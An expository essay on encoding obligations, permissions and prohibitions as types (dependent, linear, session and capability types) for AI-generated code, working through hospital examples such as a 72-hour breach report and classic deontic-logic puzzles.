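# Can Ethical Norms Be Written as Types for AI-Generated Code?

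## What is a type-level specification, and what is a norm?

A programming language's type system sorts values into kinds, such as whole numbers, pieces of text and lists, and fixes which operations go with each kind. A program called a type checker applies these rules before the code runs. It works out a type for every expression in the source code and rejects the code if an operation would receive a value of the wrong kind. Most programmers use this to catch slips, such as subtracting a name from a number. But researchers have spent decades making types more expressive, and a type can now encode who may open a file, how large a number may grow or in which order two machines exchange messages. A requirement written into a program's types in this way is a type-level specification. Code that breaks it does not compile, so it never becomes a program anyone can run.

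Norms are older than types and less orderly. They include laws, professional codes and ordinary morality, and they set out what people must, may and must not do. Hospitals and banks now do much of their work through software, so some of their norms might be written as types in that software. Whether they can be depends on what a type checker establishes and what kind of thing a norm is.

### What the checker establishes

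A function that doubles a whole number might begin with `double(x: Int): Int`. The type checker reasons that `x` is a whole number and that adding two whole numbers gives a whole number, so the result has the right type. This reasoning doesn't depend on the value of `x`, so the conclusion holds for every run. In testing, somebody chooses inputs, runs the code and examines the outputs. Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization* that tests cover finitely many inputs and guarantee nothing about the rest, while a proof covers every possible input. Type checking is proof in this sense, though it usually proves a modest statement.

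How much a type checker can rule out depends on the types. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) lists errors that ordinary types let through, such as a divisor that is a whole number but is zero, or a date whose day, month and year are all whole numbers but that does not exist. Similarly, a dose of type `Int` may be 5 milligrams or 5,000.

Checkers also have to reject some harmless code, because they give their guarantee without running the program. *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variable that refers to one of two files, depending on a condition at run time. Once the program closes one of the files, the paper's checker rejects any later write through that variable, even though on some runs the variable would refer to the file that is still open.

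### Propositions as types

A type can express a rule because of a correspondence between logic and programming. The logician Haskell Curry noticed part of this correspondence in 1934, and William Howard worked it out more fully in a 1969 manuscript. Wadler states in *Propositions as Types* that each proposition has a corresponding type, and each proof of the proposition has a corresponding program of that type.

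```
swap : (A, B) -> (B, A)
swap (a, b) = (b, a)
```

As code, this takes a pair and returns it in reverse order. As logic, the top line is the statement "if A and B, then B and A". A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B, and a proof of an "if, then" statement is a procedure that turns a proof of the "if" part into a proof of the "then" part. The bottom line of the code is such a procedure, so when the type checker accepts it, it has checked a proof. A type is *inhabited* if it has at least one value, which means that the corresponding statement has a proof. Falsehood corresponds to the empty type, which has no values.

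The correspondence holds only where programs always finish. In a language with unrestricted loops, a function can have any result type by never returning, and so "prove" anything. Wadler notes that the consistency of a logic built on typed programs depends on every computation ending. Intuitionistic type theory, which Per Martin-Löf developed from these ideas, guarantees this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) explains, but most everyday programming languages do not.

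Paulson (2023), in *Propositions as types*, is more sceptical. He holds that proof assistants (programs for writing proofs that a computer can check) do not use the correspondence, and that it fails once all proofs of a statement count as the same proof. The first claim seems too sweeping, since the Stanford entry names Coq and Agda among the proof assistants that rest on variants of Martin-Löf's theory. But the second matters for norms, because a hospital may want to know on whose authority a doctor opened a record, and a system that treats all proofs of a statement as the same cannot provide that information.

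### The kinds of type

A **dependent type** mentions values. It can be the type of evidence that this particular doctor treats this particular patient:

```
read : (d : Doctor) -> (r : Record) -> Treats d r -> Text
```

A call to `read` must supply a doctor `d`, a record `r` and a value of type `Treats d r`, and it does not compile without that value. In *Policy as Code, Policy as Type*, Fuchs (2025) builds access policies like this in Agda. Fuchs holds that a policy is a type and that the permitted actions are the well-typed ones.

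A **refinement type** is an ordinary type plus a condition, here a whole number from 0 to 40:

```
type Dose = int[v | 0 <= v && v <= 40]
```

The checker turns the program into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for arithmetic and similar theories. Jhala and Vazou keep the formulas within a logic where an algorithm can always find the answer, so that acceptance does not depend on one solver's heuristics.

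**Typestate** is a type that records the current state of a value and changes as the program operates on that value. *Modular session types for objects* (2012) uses the usual example of a file, which a program must open, may then read repeatedly, and must finally close.

```
close : OpenFile -> ClosedFile
```

As Jia and colleagues point out, this alone doesn't prevent writes to a closed file. After `g = close(f)`, the name `f` still has the type `OpenFile`, so the checker accepts a write to `f`.

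A **linear type** can close that hole, because code must use each of its values exactly once, and `close(f)` uses up `f`. In the next line the arrow `⊸` marks a function that consumes its argument exactly once:

```
administer : Approval ⊸ Receipt
```

One approval then cannot cover two injections, provided that the calling code also received the approval as linear. This condition is needed because the arrow in *Linear Haskell* (2017) restricts how a function uses its argument, but not which arguments callers may pass. *Linear Constraints* (2026) defines the arrow in GHC 9.0, a release of the Haskell compiler, the same way.

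A **session type** fixes which messages two programs may exchange, who sends each one, and in what order:

```
type Order = Send(Prescription, Recv(Confirmation, End))
```

The ward's program sends a prescription, receives a confirmation and stops. The pharmacy's program has the same type, but with every `Send` and `Recv` swapped.

A **capability** is a program value that code must hold in order to perform an action. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, give an example in the language Scala:

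```
def writeOutput(fs: FileSystem^)
```

This function can reach files because its caller passes it `fs`. The caret marks `fs` as a capability that the checker tracks, so the type of any piece of code shows which capabilities it might use. These devices overlap a good deal in practice. For example, Jia and colleagues build both typestate and session types out of capabilities.

### The trusted base

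Every guarantee of this sort depends on a trusted base, which is everything the checker takes for granted: the checker itself, the libraries, the inputs, and any postulates (statements the checker accepts without proof). Odersky and colleagues state that they trust the Scala compiler, their own capability library, the runtime that executes the code and, if there is one, a local language model that handles classified text. They do not trust the cloud model that writes the code, the code itself, or anything the program reads from outside.

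Postulates can be easy to miss. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) explains that in Liquid Haskell, a refinement checker for Haskell, the keyword `assume` makes the checker accept a function's declared type without checking the function against it. Fuchs uses postulates for facts that come from external services. In the hospital example, somebody has to produce the values of type `Treats d r`, presumably from a staff database. If the database lists the wrong doctor, the code still compiles and lets that doctor read the record.

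### Norms

A norm, as the term is used here, is a standard for what someone ought to do, may do or must not do. An *obligation* requires an act, a *permission* allows it and a *prohibition* rules it out. Deontic logic is the logic of these three. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, the central figure in its early history, lectured on norms at St Andrews around 1960. In the Gifford Archives' *On Norms In General*, he contrasts the laws of nature, which describe, with the laws of the state, which prescribe. Astronomers correct a supposed law of nature if the planets depart from it, whereas the authorities first try to correct people who depart from a law of the state.

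Logicians write these as O, P and F. The traditional scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, takes obligation as basic and defines the others from it, with ¬ for "not":

- F*p* = O¬*p*: a prohibition on reading the record is an obligation not to read it.
- P*p* = ¬O¬*p*: reading is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain.

Von Wright accepted that "ought" and "must not" can each be defined in terms of the other, but left open whether a permission is only the absence of a prohibition.

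The same encyclopedia entry stresses that people can violate obligations, so "it is obligatory that *p*" does not imply *p*. A type-level specification is different because a program that violates it never runs. It resembles the rules of chess, von Wright's example, which determine what counts as a move. Someone who ignores those rules altogether isn't playing chess at all. Writing a legal prohibition as a type therefore changes what kind of norm it is, at least for the program. This change makes the idea attractive but also causes several difficulties.

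### Moral norms, legal norms and requirements

A *legal norm* has an identifiable source. Von Wright describes an authority that issues the norm to certain subjects, makes it known, attaches a sanction and can amend it later. A *moral norm* need not have any of these features. In the Gifford Archives' *The Analysis of Norms*, he observes that if moral principles were prescriptions, we should be able to say who gave the moral law. A programmer formalising a statute at least has a text to work from, which is often missing for a moral norm.

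A *technical requirement*, as Jackson and Zave (1995) define it in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, is a relationship that the customer wants to hold in the world. A specification is machine behaviour that is sufficient to bring it about. Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying, but the controlling computer cannot detect an entry. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. Keeping the barrier locked satisfies the requirement only because visitors cannot enter without pushing it and it does not move when locked. On their account, a proper specification mentions only events that the machine shares with its surroundings, constrains only what the machine controls, and never depends on the future.

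Types have the same limits. Suppose a hospital, because of its moral duty not to harm patients, requires that no patient receive more than 40 milligrams of some drug. The type `Dose` can ensure that the program never sends the pump a number above 40. But the patient could still receive more than 40 milligrams if the pump delivers the wrong amount or a nurse has already given a dose by hand.

### Four hospital norms

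The four norms below are simplified examples, not quotations from a statute or a clinical guideline.

| Norm | Character | When it applies | Facts a program would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the maximum dose | Prohibition | Whenever someone gives the drug | The dose, and the limit for this drug and patient |
| Only the treating doctor may read the record | Permission for one person, prohibition for the rest | At every attempt to read | Who is asking, and who treats the patient |
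| Report a data breach within 72 hours | Obligation | After a breach | When the clock started, and whether the report has gone out |
| Act with reasonable care | Obligation | Always | No agreed list |

The dose limit looks the easiest, since it compares two numbers. The word "only" makes the record norm a compound, because a program must both let the treating doctor in and keep everyone else out. The breach norm is what von Wright calls hypothetical, because it applies only if something else happens first. It also leaves open when to comply, as in his example of a stranger who must report to the police within a week and may go today or tomorrow. The reasonable-care norm names no particular act, and its wording does not settle which facts count.

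### Why AI-generated code makes this practical

People could instead read the code and judge whether it respects the four norms. Lahiri argues that this safeguard is weakening, because AI systems write code faster than people can review it and because the faulty code looks correct. His example is the instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Code from a typical model returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and contains nothing that looks like a bug, but it is wrong if the user wanted every repeated number gone and expected 1, 3, 4.

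A type checker's result depends only on the code and the types, so nobody has to know or trust the author. Odersky and colleagues assume that the model writing the code may be working for an attacker, and they run its code only if it compiles.

People then have to get the types right. Lahiri concedes that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because it is supposed to capture the user's intention. Odersky and colleagues add that precise specifications of everything an agent should do are often unavailable or impractical, and they offer types as a lighter compromise, in a notation short enough for people to read. If they are right, a hospital could concentrate on a few pages of types and leave most of the code unread. For that to be worthwhile, we need to know how obligations, permissions and prohibitions map onto types, which norms keep their meaning when translated,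 and what cannot be stated formally.

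## How do "must", "may" and "must not" translate into types?

A type checker can enforce a norm only by rejecting code, so a programmer who writes a norm as a type has to make every violation a type error. This is easy for "must not", takes some care for "may", and is hard for "must".

### Must not

The simplest way to forbid an action is to provide no function that performs it. If the library for a hospital's audit log has functions to read and append entries but none to delete them, code cannot delete an entry through the library. This works only if programs have no other way to access the log. A program that can also run operating-system commands can delete the whole file, so the language has to prevent that too.

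Most prohibitions depend on circumstances. For these the programmer keeps the operation and makes it demand evidence:

```
share : (r : Record) -> (c : Company) -> MayReceive c r -> Unit
```

Suppose sending record `r` to company `c` requires a value of type `MayReceive c r`, and the library builds such a value only from proof that `c` is a laboratory working on the patient's samples. For an advertiser, the type has no values, so a call that sends the advertiser the record does not compile.

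Logicians write "must not *p*" as O¬*p*, where O means "it is obligatory that". The ¬*p* corresponds to the type `p -> Empty`, which has a value only if *p* has no proof. But ordinary types have no counterpart for the O, which lets a norm still hold when someone violates it.

### May

The function `share` also expresses a permission, because a laboratory with the right evidence may receive the record. A capability expresses permission for a whole class of actions, such as access to files. Either way, the programmer has to choose a default. *Event Systems and Access Control*, by Méry and Merz, allows a policy to leave some cases neither permitted nor forbidden, but types don't allow this. Every case the policy omits is forbidden if the operation requires evidence and permitted if it doesn't.

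"May" also has two senses, which Méry and Merz separate with the example of a bank. They call an event feasible if the system could perform it next. The bank's policy permits a new loan only if the risk is low or medium. This is a limit: a loan is feasible only where the policy permits it, but the bank need not grant one. A client's right to make extra repayments up to an agreed sum works the other way round, because whenever the client has the right, the repayment must be feasible. In types the difference can be as small as one word:

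```
read  : (d : Doctor) -> (r : Record) -> Treats d r -> Text
read' : (d : Doctor) -> (r : Record) -> Treats d r -> Maybe Text
```

A value of type `Maybe Text` is either a text or nothing. A version of `read'` that returns nothing to every doctor has the correct type, so the type only limits who may read. The type of `read` comes closer to expressing a right, since in a language where programs always finish, a doctor with evidence always gets a text. The text might be empty, and to rule that out, the result type would have to mention the contents of the record. The doctor also depends on the staff database to issue the evidence.

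### Must

An obligation requires something to happen, so the programmer has to turn its absence into a type error. One way is a return type:

```
handle : Breach -> Report
```

The body of `handle` does not compile unless it ends in a value of type `Report`. But a report in the computer's memory has not reached anybody, and the calling code could throw it away. A linear token is stricter. Suppose that the library creates a value of the linear type `Duty` whenever the program records a breach, and that only one function uses it up:

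```
file : Duty ⊸ Report -> Receipt
```

Code that finishes with the `Duty` still unused does not compile. A session type extends this to an exchange of messages. Once the hospital's program opens a channel of type `Send(Report, Recv(Receipt, End))`, it must send a report and then receive a receipt, and the checker rejects code that stops before `End`.

Even so, a language with linear types and unrestricted recursion accepts this function:

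```
stall : Duty ⊸ Receipt
stall d = stall d
```

It uses `d` exactly once, by passing it to itself, and it never files anything.

Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that nothing bad happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A safety violation occurs at a definite moment and can't be undone later. No finite part of a program's run can show a liveness violation, because the required event might still happen. Méry and Merz classify permissions and prohibitions as safety properties and obligations as liveness properties. Rights are neither, because they concern what the system could do next, regardless of what it actually does.

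Méry and Merz reject treating an obligation as a prohibition on everything except the required act, because a user who has to change a password must be free to log in first. They offer two other readings. On the strict reading, the duty stands until someone performs the act. On the weak reading, it also ends when its condition no longer holds, as when a borrower who owes monthly instalments pays off the whole loan early. A linear token gives the strict reading unless the programmer adds another way to use it up, such as `cancel : Duty ⊸ FalseAlarm -> Unit`.

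A language in which every program must finish rejects `stall`. But servers are supposed to run indefinitely, and the recursion that keeps them running can also postpone a duty forever. *Diamonds are not forever* (2020) addresses this with a language whose types can express liveness. It separates the time steps of temporal logic from the steps that recursion uses, so programmers can use a powerful form of recursion and still prove that an awaited event arrives. *Fair Termination of Multiparty Sessions* (2022) instead relaxes the termination requirement. Its type system lets a run go on forever only if it repeatedly could have ended, so it accepts more programs than strict termination does.

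Types have an advantage here over monitors, which watch a program while it runs. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) reports Schneider's result that a basic monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties. A monitor can use only what has happened so far in a run, but a type checker analyzes the code, so it can establish some facts about the future of every run.

| Norm | Encoding | What the checker rejects | What stays open |
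|---|---|---|---|
| Must not | A missing operation, or evidence whose type is empty | Any call that would perform the act | Other routes to the same effect |
| May, as a limit | A capability or evidence that the operation demands | A call without it | Whether the evidence is true |
| May, as a right | A result type with no option to refuse | An implementation that can refuse | Whether the person can obtain the evidence |
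| Must, eventually | A return type, linear token or remaining session steps, in a language that guarantees progress | Code that drops the duty or postpones it for ever | How long it takes, and whether anyone starts the program |
| Must, by a deadline | A receipt with a time inside the limit | Code that treats a late receipt as punctual | Clocks, networks and people |

### The 72-hour breach report

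The hospital must report a data breach within 72 hours. The obvious type for this demands a punctual receipt:

```
type OnTime = Receipt[r | r.time <= noticed + 72h]

respond : Duty ⊸ OnTime
```

Nobody can write `respond` without assuming that the regulator's server will answer in time. The report has to reach that server over a network, and the server may be down. On the branch where sending fails, the code has no value of type `OnTime` to return, so the checker rightly rejects it. A programmer could get past the checker by adding the assumption as a postulate, but the trusted base would then contain an unproved claim about the server. As in Jackson and Zave's zoo, the requirement concerns something the machine does not control.

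So the types have to admit failure:

```
file     : Duty ⊸ Report -> Sent(Receipt) or Failed(Duty)
escalate : Duty ⊸ Officer -> Ticket

respond : Nat -> Duty ⊸ (Receipt or Ticket)
respond 0     d = escalate(d, privacyOfficer)
respond (n+1) d = case file(d, draft) of
                    Sent(r)   -> r
                    Failed(d) -> respond n d
```

The number at the start counts the attempts left. Each attempt uses up the duty, and a failed attempt returns it, so the code still has to deal with it. When no attempts remain, the program hands the duty to a person. Because the count goes down with each attempt, a termination checker accepts the recursion, provided `file` eventually stops.

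If this code compiles, every duty that reaches `respond` ends in a receipt or a ticket. Any function that needs a punctual report can require a value of type `OnTime`, so the calling code must compare the times before it can pass a receipt on. These checks are useful in a busy hospital because a forgotten branch in the error handling is the sort of mistake that reviewers miss.

The type still expresses much less than the norm. It requires the program to report a breach or give it to a person, but it sets no deadline. Nothing limits the hours between attempts, so `respond` could finish correctly on the fifth day. The program creates a duty only when somebody notices a breach, and the value `noticed` is whatever that person or some detector entered. The time on the receipt is only as accurate as the clock that produced it. If the acknowledgement gets lost on the way back, `file` returns `Failed`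 although the report arrived, and the regulator receives it twice. A power cut wipes the token from memory. The hospital can store its duties in a database, but the checker cannot then ensure that the program reads them back after a restart. The privacy officer may also be on holiday when the program hands over a breach.

Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, builds this limitation into the type system of BPFence, which enforces security policies inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The types separate policies that can be violated by an event the kernel can block, by an event it can only observe, or by an expired deadline. The type checker lets an operator attach the responses "deny" and "kill" only to policies of the first type. For the other two, the strongest response it allows is an alert.

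One of Galletta's examples requires programs to close every file within five seconds of opening it. The kernel can block both opening and closing, but the policy still gets the deadline type because a program violates it by failing to close a file in time. The monitor's verdict is "pending" during the five seconds and becomes permanently "violated" if they pass without a closure. A deadline removes one difficulty of liveness by giving the violation a definite moment. But the monitor can only detect the violation, not prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing.

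*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* describes work by Ligatti and colleagues on monitors that can also insert actions into a run. Such a monitor could send a bare notification itself in the seventy-first hour. Software can therefore fulfill an obligation if it can perform the required act, though even then the network has to be working.

### Regimentation and enforcement

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners interact under common rules, distinguish the *regimentation* of norms from their *enforcement* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*). Regimentation makes violation impossible. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) defines enforcement as letting agents act, then responding when a violation or fulfilment is detected. A ticket barrier regiments the duty to pay for a train journey, while an inspector who fines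 passengers without tickets enforces it.

Ordinary typing is regimentation. A program that would send a patient's record to an advertiser never runs, so there is no violation to log, punish or excuse. For the code's author, type checking can fairly be described as enforcement, since the author can write the forbidden line and the checker detects it and returns an error message. But the norm is about what happens to patients' records, and the program that handles them cannot send them to an advertiser.

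The known drawbacks of regimentation therefore carry over to types. *Governing Governance* (2017) notes that regimentation assumes somebody can build the hard constraint, and that it leaves no room for circumstances in which people should break the norm, such as speeding in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adds that it reduces the agents' autonomy. I doubt that the loss of autonomy matters much when the agent is generated code, but it matters more when that code blocks a nurse who has to work through it.

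The breach example needs both regimentation and enforcement. Its types regiment the bookkeeping, so code cannot lose a duty. They leave the deadline to a supervisor or regulator, who enforces it by checking late receipts and open tickets. The hospital's obligations after missing the deadline are contrary-to-duty norms, which a type can express only if it first represents the violation as having happened.

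### One party's permission is another's duty

So far each norm has applied to one party, but reporting a breach also requires someone to receive the report. Pace and Schapachnik (2012), in *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems*, argue that contracts generally involve both parties in this way. If John's contract permits him to withdraw cash, the bank must let him do so when he tries. If it obliges him to pay an annual fee, the bank must accept the payment. They model each party as an automaton, a set of states with labelled transitions between them, and the parties perform shared actions together. Party *p* has permission to do *a* if the other party offers at least one transition that includes *a* and does not force *p* to break some other duty. On this account, a regulator whose server refuses reports is in breach of contract, and the hospital's `Failed` branch records the regulator's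 violation.

The model also shows why a violated permission is hard to define. John violates his obligation in a transition, by taking a step that doesn't include the fee. The bank violates John's permission in a state, by offering no suitable transition, and the record of events may not show this. If John stays at home on a day when the bank would have refused him, the record is the same as if the bank had been willing. Finding the violation requires knowing what would have happened if he had tried.

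*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) instead records attempts. In its example, two robots have to lift packages together, and each may go to its charging port in between. An obligation to lift requires both robots to attempt the lift, and a prohibition requires that at least one does not. A permission requires only that if one robot attempts the action, the other enables it. Recording attempts makes blame easier to assign, because it shows which robot did not try, while a record of successful actions would show only that no lift took place. But under this definition of permission, if John never tries to withdraw money, the bank has not violated anything. Pace and Schapachnik's definition seems closer to what a customer means by being allowed to withdraw money, but Kharraz and colleagues' definition is easier to apply to a log.

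### Matching duties in session types

Session types pair up duties in much the same way, through an operation called *duality*. Dardha and Pérez (2018), in *Comparing Type Systems for Deadlock-Freedom*, give the standard definition. The dual swaps every send and receive, as in the pharmacy's half of the prescription exchange, and also replaces each choice that a party makes with an offer of the same options. Suppose the hospital may amend its report:

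```
Hospital  = Send(Report, Choose{ done:  End,
                                 amend: Send(Report, End) })
Regulator = Recv(Report, Offer{  done:  End,
                                 amend: Recv(Report, End) })
```

`Send` obliges the hospital to send, and the matching `Recv` obliges the regulator to accept. `Choose` permits the hospital to take either option, and the matching `Offer` obliges the regulator to be ready for both. If the regulator's code has no branch for `amend`, the code does not compile, even if no hospital ever amends a report. The missing branch is a violated permission in Pace and Schapachnik's sense, a state that lacks a transition. Types work better than logs for permissions between two programs because the checker can find this violation in the code, without a record of past behaviour.

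Bartoletti, Cimoli and Pinna (2014), in *A note on two notions of compliance*, make the duty-based reading precise by treating a session as a game. Any step a party can currently take counts as an obligation. The party meets it by taking the step or by choosing an alternative that excludes it, and is culpable if it leaves the step open forever. They prove that one party's session type complies with the other's exactly when that party wins by always being ready to take every available step. The proof assumes fair play, because an unfair scheduler could keep an honest party from ever acting.

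Duality checks each conversation separately, so it can miss deadlocks when two parties hold several. For example, a hospital might send a report on one channel and then an invoice on another, while the regulator waits for the invoice before it will accept the report. Each channel's types match, so the code compiles, but both programs wait for ever. Dardha and Pérez use a process with this structure to show that ordinary session typing permits deadlock. They also describe a remedy by Naoki Kobayashi, which gives each action two numbers. One ranks a party's obligation to become ready for the action, and the other ranks its assurance that the partner will be ready too. An obligation may wait only on assurances with lower numbers, and for each assurance the partner must have a matching obligation whose number is no higher. In the hospital example, the two programs wait on each other, so these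 rules would require a number to be lower than itself, and the checker rejects the code.

The standard definition of duality also fails for some recursive types, in which the messages are channels of the type being defined. Bernardi and Hennessy (2016) show in *Using Higher-Order Contracts to Model Session Types* that the standard dual of such a type does not describe a partner that complies, and they construct a more complicated dual that does.

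A larger worry is that the other party's code may never have passed a type checker. Bartoletti, Scalas and colleagues (2012), in *Honesty by Typing*, describe an online shop that has run out of bananas. It orders some from a distributor and then quotes the buyer a price. If the buyer cancels, the shop's code has no step to cancel the distributor's order, so the distributor waits for a payment or cancellation that never comes. The marketplace software then penalises the shop, and a malicious buyer can repeat the trick until the shop's reputation is ruined. Their type system accepts a program only if it keeps all its contracts whatever its partners do. Typing complements the marketplace's enforcement by letting the shop's owner check beforehand that the code will never break a contract. *Combining behavioural types with security analysis* (2015) notes that run-time monitoring cannot enforce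 this kind of honesty, so the analysis must happen before the program runs. No algorithm can decide honesty for every program, so the type checker rejects some programs that would have kept every contract.

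## Can a type theory represent a duty that is broken?

Suppose the hospital sends its breach report on the fifth day. It had a duty to report within 72 hours and broke it, and it may now have a new duty, such as explaining the delay. A program that handles the late report has to represent all of this. The type `OnTime` can't do that alone, because a value of `OnTime` is missing both when the hospital broke its duty and when it never had one.

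Logicians have been formalising duties since 1926 and have had a lot of trouble with broken ones. The same problems arise in type theory, where a bad axiom becomes a function that anyone can call without a type error.

### Standard deontic logic

The usual reference point is standard deontic logic. It adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it two axioms and a rule of its own:

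- **K**: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is too, then so is its "then" part.
- **D**: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation**: if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

The standard interpretation uses possible worlds. For each world, at least one world is acceptable, and O*p* is true if *p* holds in all the acceptable ones. The actual world need not be among them, so a broken duty can be written as O*p* together with ¬*p* without contradiction.

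Necessitation oddly makes every logical truth obligatory, so the hospital has a duty that it either rain or not rain. According to the encyclopedia, few logicians defend this result on its merits, and most treat the rule as a technical convenience.

### Can norms have a logic at all?

In the 1930s the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised an earlier difficulty. A valid inference passes truth from premises to conclusion, but "Report the breach!" is neither true nor false, so commands should not be able to serve as premises or conclusions. Yet "Report every breach!" and "This is a breach" seem to imply "Report this!" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this dilemma as a puzzle about the very idea of a deontic logic. *Ibn Ḥazm on Heteronomous Imperatives* (Rahman, Zidani and Young, 2022) describes how the underlying problem arose much earlier, after Roman jurists brought Stoic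 logic into legal reasoning, where norms had to serve both as prescriptions and as propositions that are true or false.

Propositions as types makes the dilemma concrete, because a value of type `Report` is the report that the command demands, not the command itself. A common way out is to reason about the statement that a norm is in force, since that statement can be true or false. A value of type `InForce rule` could then be a reference to the statute. This seems good enough for software, but the types then describe norms that somebody else has issued.

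### Ross's letter and Chisholm's neighbours

In 1941 the jurist Alf Ross noticed that a duty to post a letter appears to imply a duty to post it or burn it. Standard deontic logic proves this from the theorem "if *p*, then *p* or *q*". Necessitation gives O(*p* → (*p* ∨ *q*)), and K then gives O*p* → O(*p* ∨ *q*).

Defenders of the logic reply that the weaker duty is harmless, because someone who burns the letter still breaks the original duty. With types, whether the weaker statement is harmless depends on who receives it. Code that calls a function with result type `Posted` can safely treat the result as `Posted or Burned`. But if a hospital derives the specification `Posted or Burned` from its duty to post the letter and gives a programmer only that specification, code that burns the letter will compile.

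Roderick Chisholm's puzzle, from 1963, does more damage. It consists of four sentences that seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them.
4. He does not go.

The rule for staying at home is a contrary-to-duty norm, since it applies only after Jones has broken his duty to go. Write *g* for going and *t* for telling. The sentences become O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*, and a contradiction follows:

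- By K, O(*g* → *t*) gives O*g* → O*t*. Since O*g* holds, so does O*t*.
- Since ¬*g* holds, ¬*g* → O¬*t* gives O¬*t*.
- By D, O*t* gives ¬O¬*t*, which contradicts O¬*t*.

The formulas for the two conditional sentences have different shapes, and giving them the same shape makes one of them redundant. If the rule about telling becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. If the rule for staying at home becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from O*g*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reports that in many similar logics, too, the formal versions either contradict each other or lose their independence.

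The contradiction also type-checks. Below, `Not a` abbreviates `a -> Empty`, `ap` is axiom K and `conflict` is axiom D:

```
ap       : O (a -> b) -> O a -> O b
conflict : O a -> O (Not a) -> Empty

go     : O Go
tell   : O (Go -> Tell)
quiet  : Not Go -> O (Not Tell)
stayed : Not Go

oops : Empty
oops = conflict (ap tell go) (quiet stayed)
```

Code can use a value of `Empty` to produce a value of any type, including the evidence that an advertiser may receive a patient's record. A programmer who enters Jones's situation as postulates disables every check that depends on evidence, and the compiler gives no warning.

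### Monads, comonads and Mally's system

At least the O in that code does not turn duties into facts or facts into duties. The modal types that programmers already have separate the two less strictly. Some legal languages still treat duty as a modal type. For example, L4, a language for writing legal rules as code, has a type called `DEONTIC`, which Legalese's *Type Theory* describes as an effect type with a modal reading.

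In functional languages the commonest type for effects is the *monad*, a type constructor with two operations:

```
return : a -> M a
bind   : M a -> (a -> M b) -> M b
```

Programmers use monads for computations that may fail, read files or ask for input. Every monad M has an operation, `return`, that turns a value of type A into a value of type M A. If M means "it is obligatory that", `return` makes whatever happens obligatory, so if a hospital's records leak, it follows that the hospital ought to have leaked them. The necessitation rule in modal logic also goes from A to "it is obligatory that A", but only when A can be proved without assumptions. `return` accepts any value, including a fact that the program has just read from a database.

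A *comonad* reverses the direction. Programmers use it for values that come with a context, and its basic operation takes the value out:

```
extract : W a -> a
```

As a law about duty, this means every duty is met. A duty to report, combined with evidence that nobody reported, would yield a value of `Empty`.

A duty type with both operations would reproduce the first formal system of deontic logic, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic* explains how Mally's axioms make A equivalent to "A is obligatory". Under one axiom, if U is obligatory and the ordinary implication "if U, then A" is true, then A is obligatory. Under another, some U is obligatory. If A is any true statement, "if U, then A" is also true, so A is obligatory.

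For the other direction, suppose that A is obligatory but false. A false statement implies everything, including "not U", so "not U" is obligatory. Mally's fifth axiom rules that out. So A is not false, which in classical logic means it is true.

The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to Mally's axiom. John has stolen and ought to go to jail, but he is so ill that he will die if he goes. Mally's axiom implies that John ought to die. Standard deontic logic does not allow this inference because its axiom K requires the implication itself to be obligatory, and "if John goes to jail, he will die" is only a fact about his health.

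Mally found several of his theorems surprising, but he defended them as describing a kind of correct willing that accords with the facts. In 1939 Karl Menger proved the equivalence and observed that one could insert or delete the sign for "ought" anywhere without changing anything. Almost all later deontic logicians have agreed that this ruins the system.

A constructive logic removes only half of the problem. Lokhorst's *An Intuitionistic Reformulation of Mally's Deontic Logic* (2013) rebuilds Mally's system without the law that every statement is either true or false, and the new version no longer proves that duties are met. It still proves that facts are obligatory, and it makes "obligatory" equivalent to "permitted". A review of the paper adds that in this system a prohibition holds exactly when the forbidden thing does not happen, so nobody could ever break a prohibition.

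Lokhorst concedes that the result is unacceptable as a deontic logic, but it makes sense as a *lax logic*, in which the operator means "correct, provided certain constraints hold". Engineers use such logics to verify circuits and control access to systems. The characteristic law of lax logic, (A → OB) ↔ (OA → OB), yields both `return` and `bind`. So a monad is a reasonable type for a pending task, where `return` only means that an existing report counts as a finished job, but the monad doesn't express who is at fault if the job is never finished.

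### Obligation as a judgement about a choice

Rahman, Granström and Farjami take a different route within Martin-Löf's type theory. They put no operator in front of a proposition. An obligation, on their account, is a rule about a choice between performing an act and omitting it, and the rule attaches a verdict to each. Rahman, Zidani and Young share this formal analysis and connect it with Ibn Ḥazm of Córdoba (994–1064), who defined five legal categories by their consequences:

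| Category | If we do it | If we do not |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Reward | Sanction |
| Forbidden | Sanction | Reward |
| Recommended | Reward | Neither |
| Reprehended | Neither | Reward |
| Evenly permissible | Neither | Neither |

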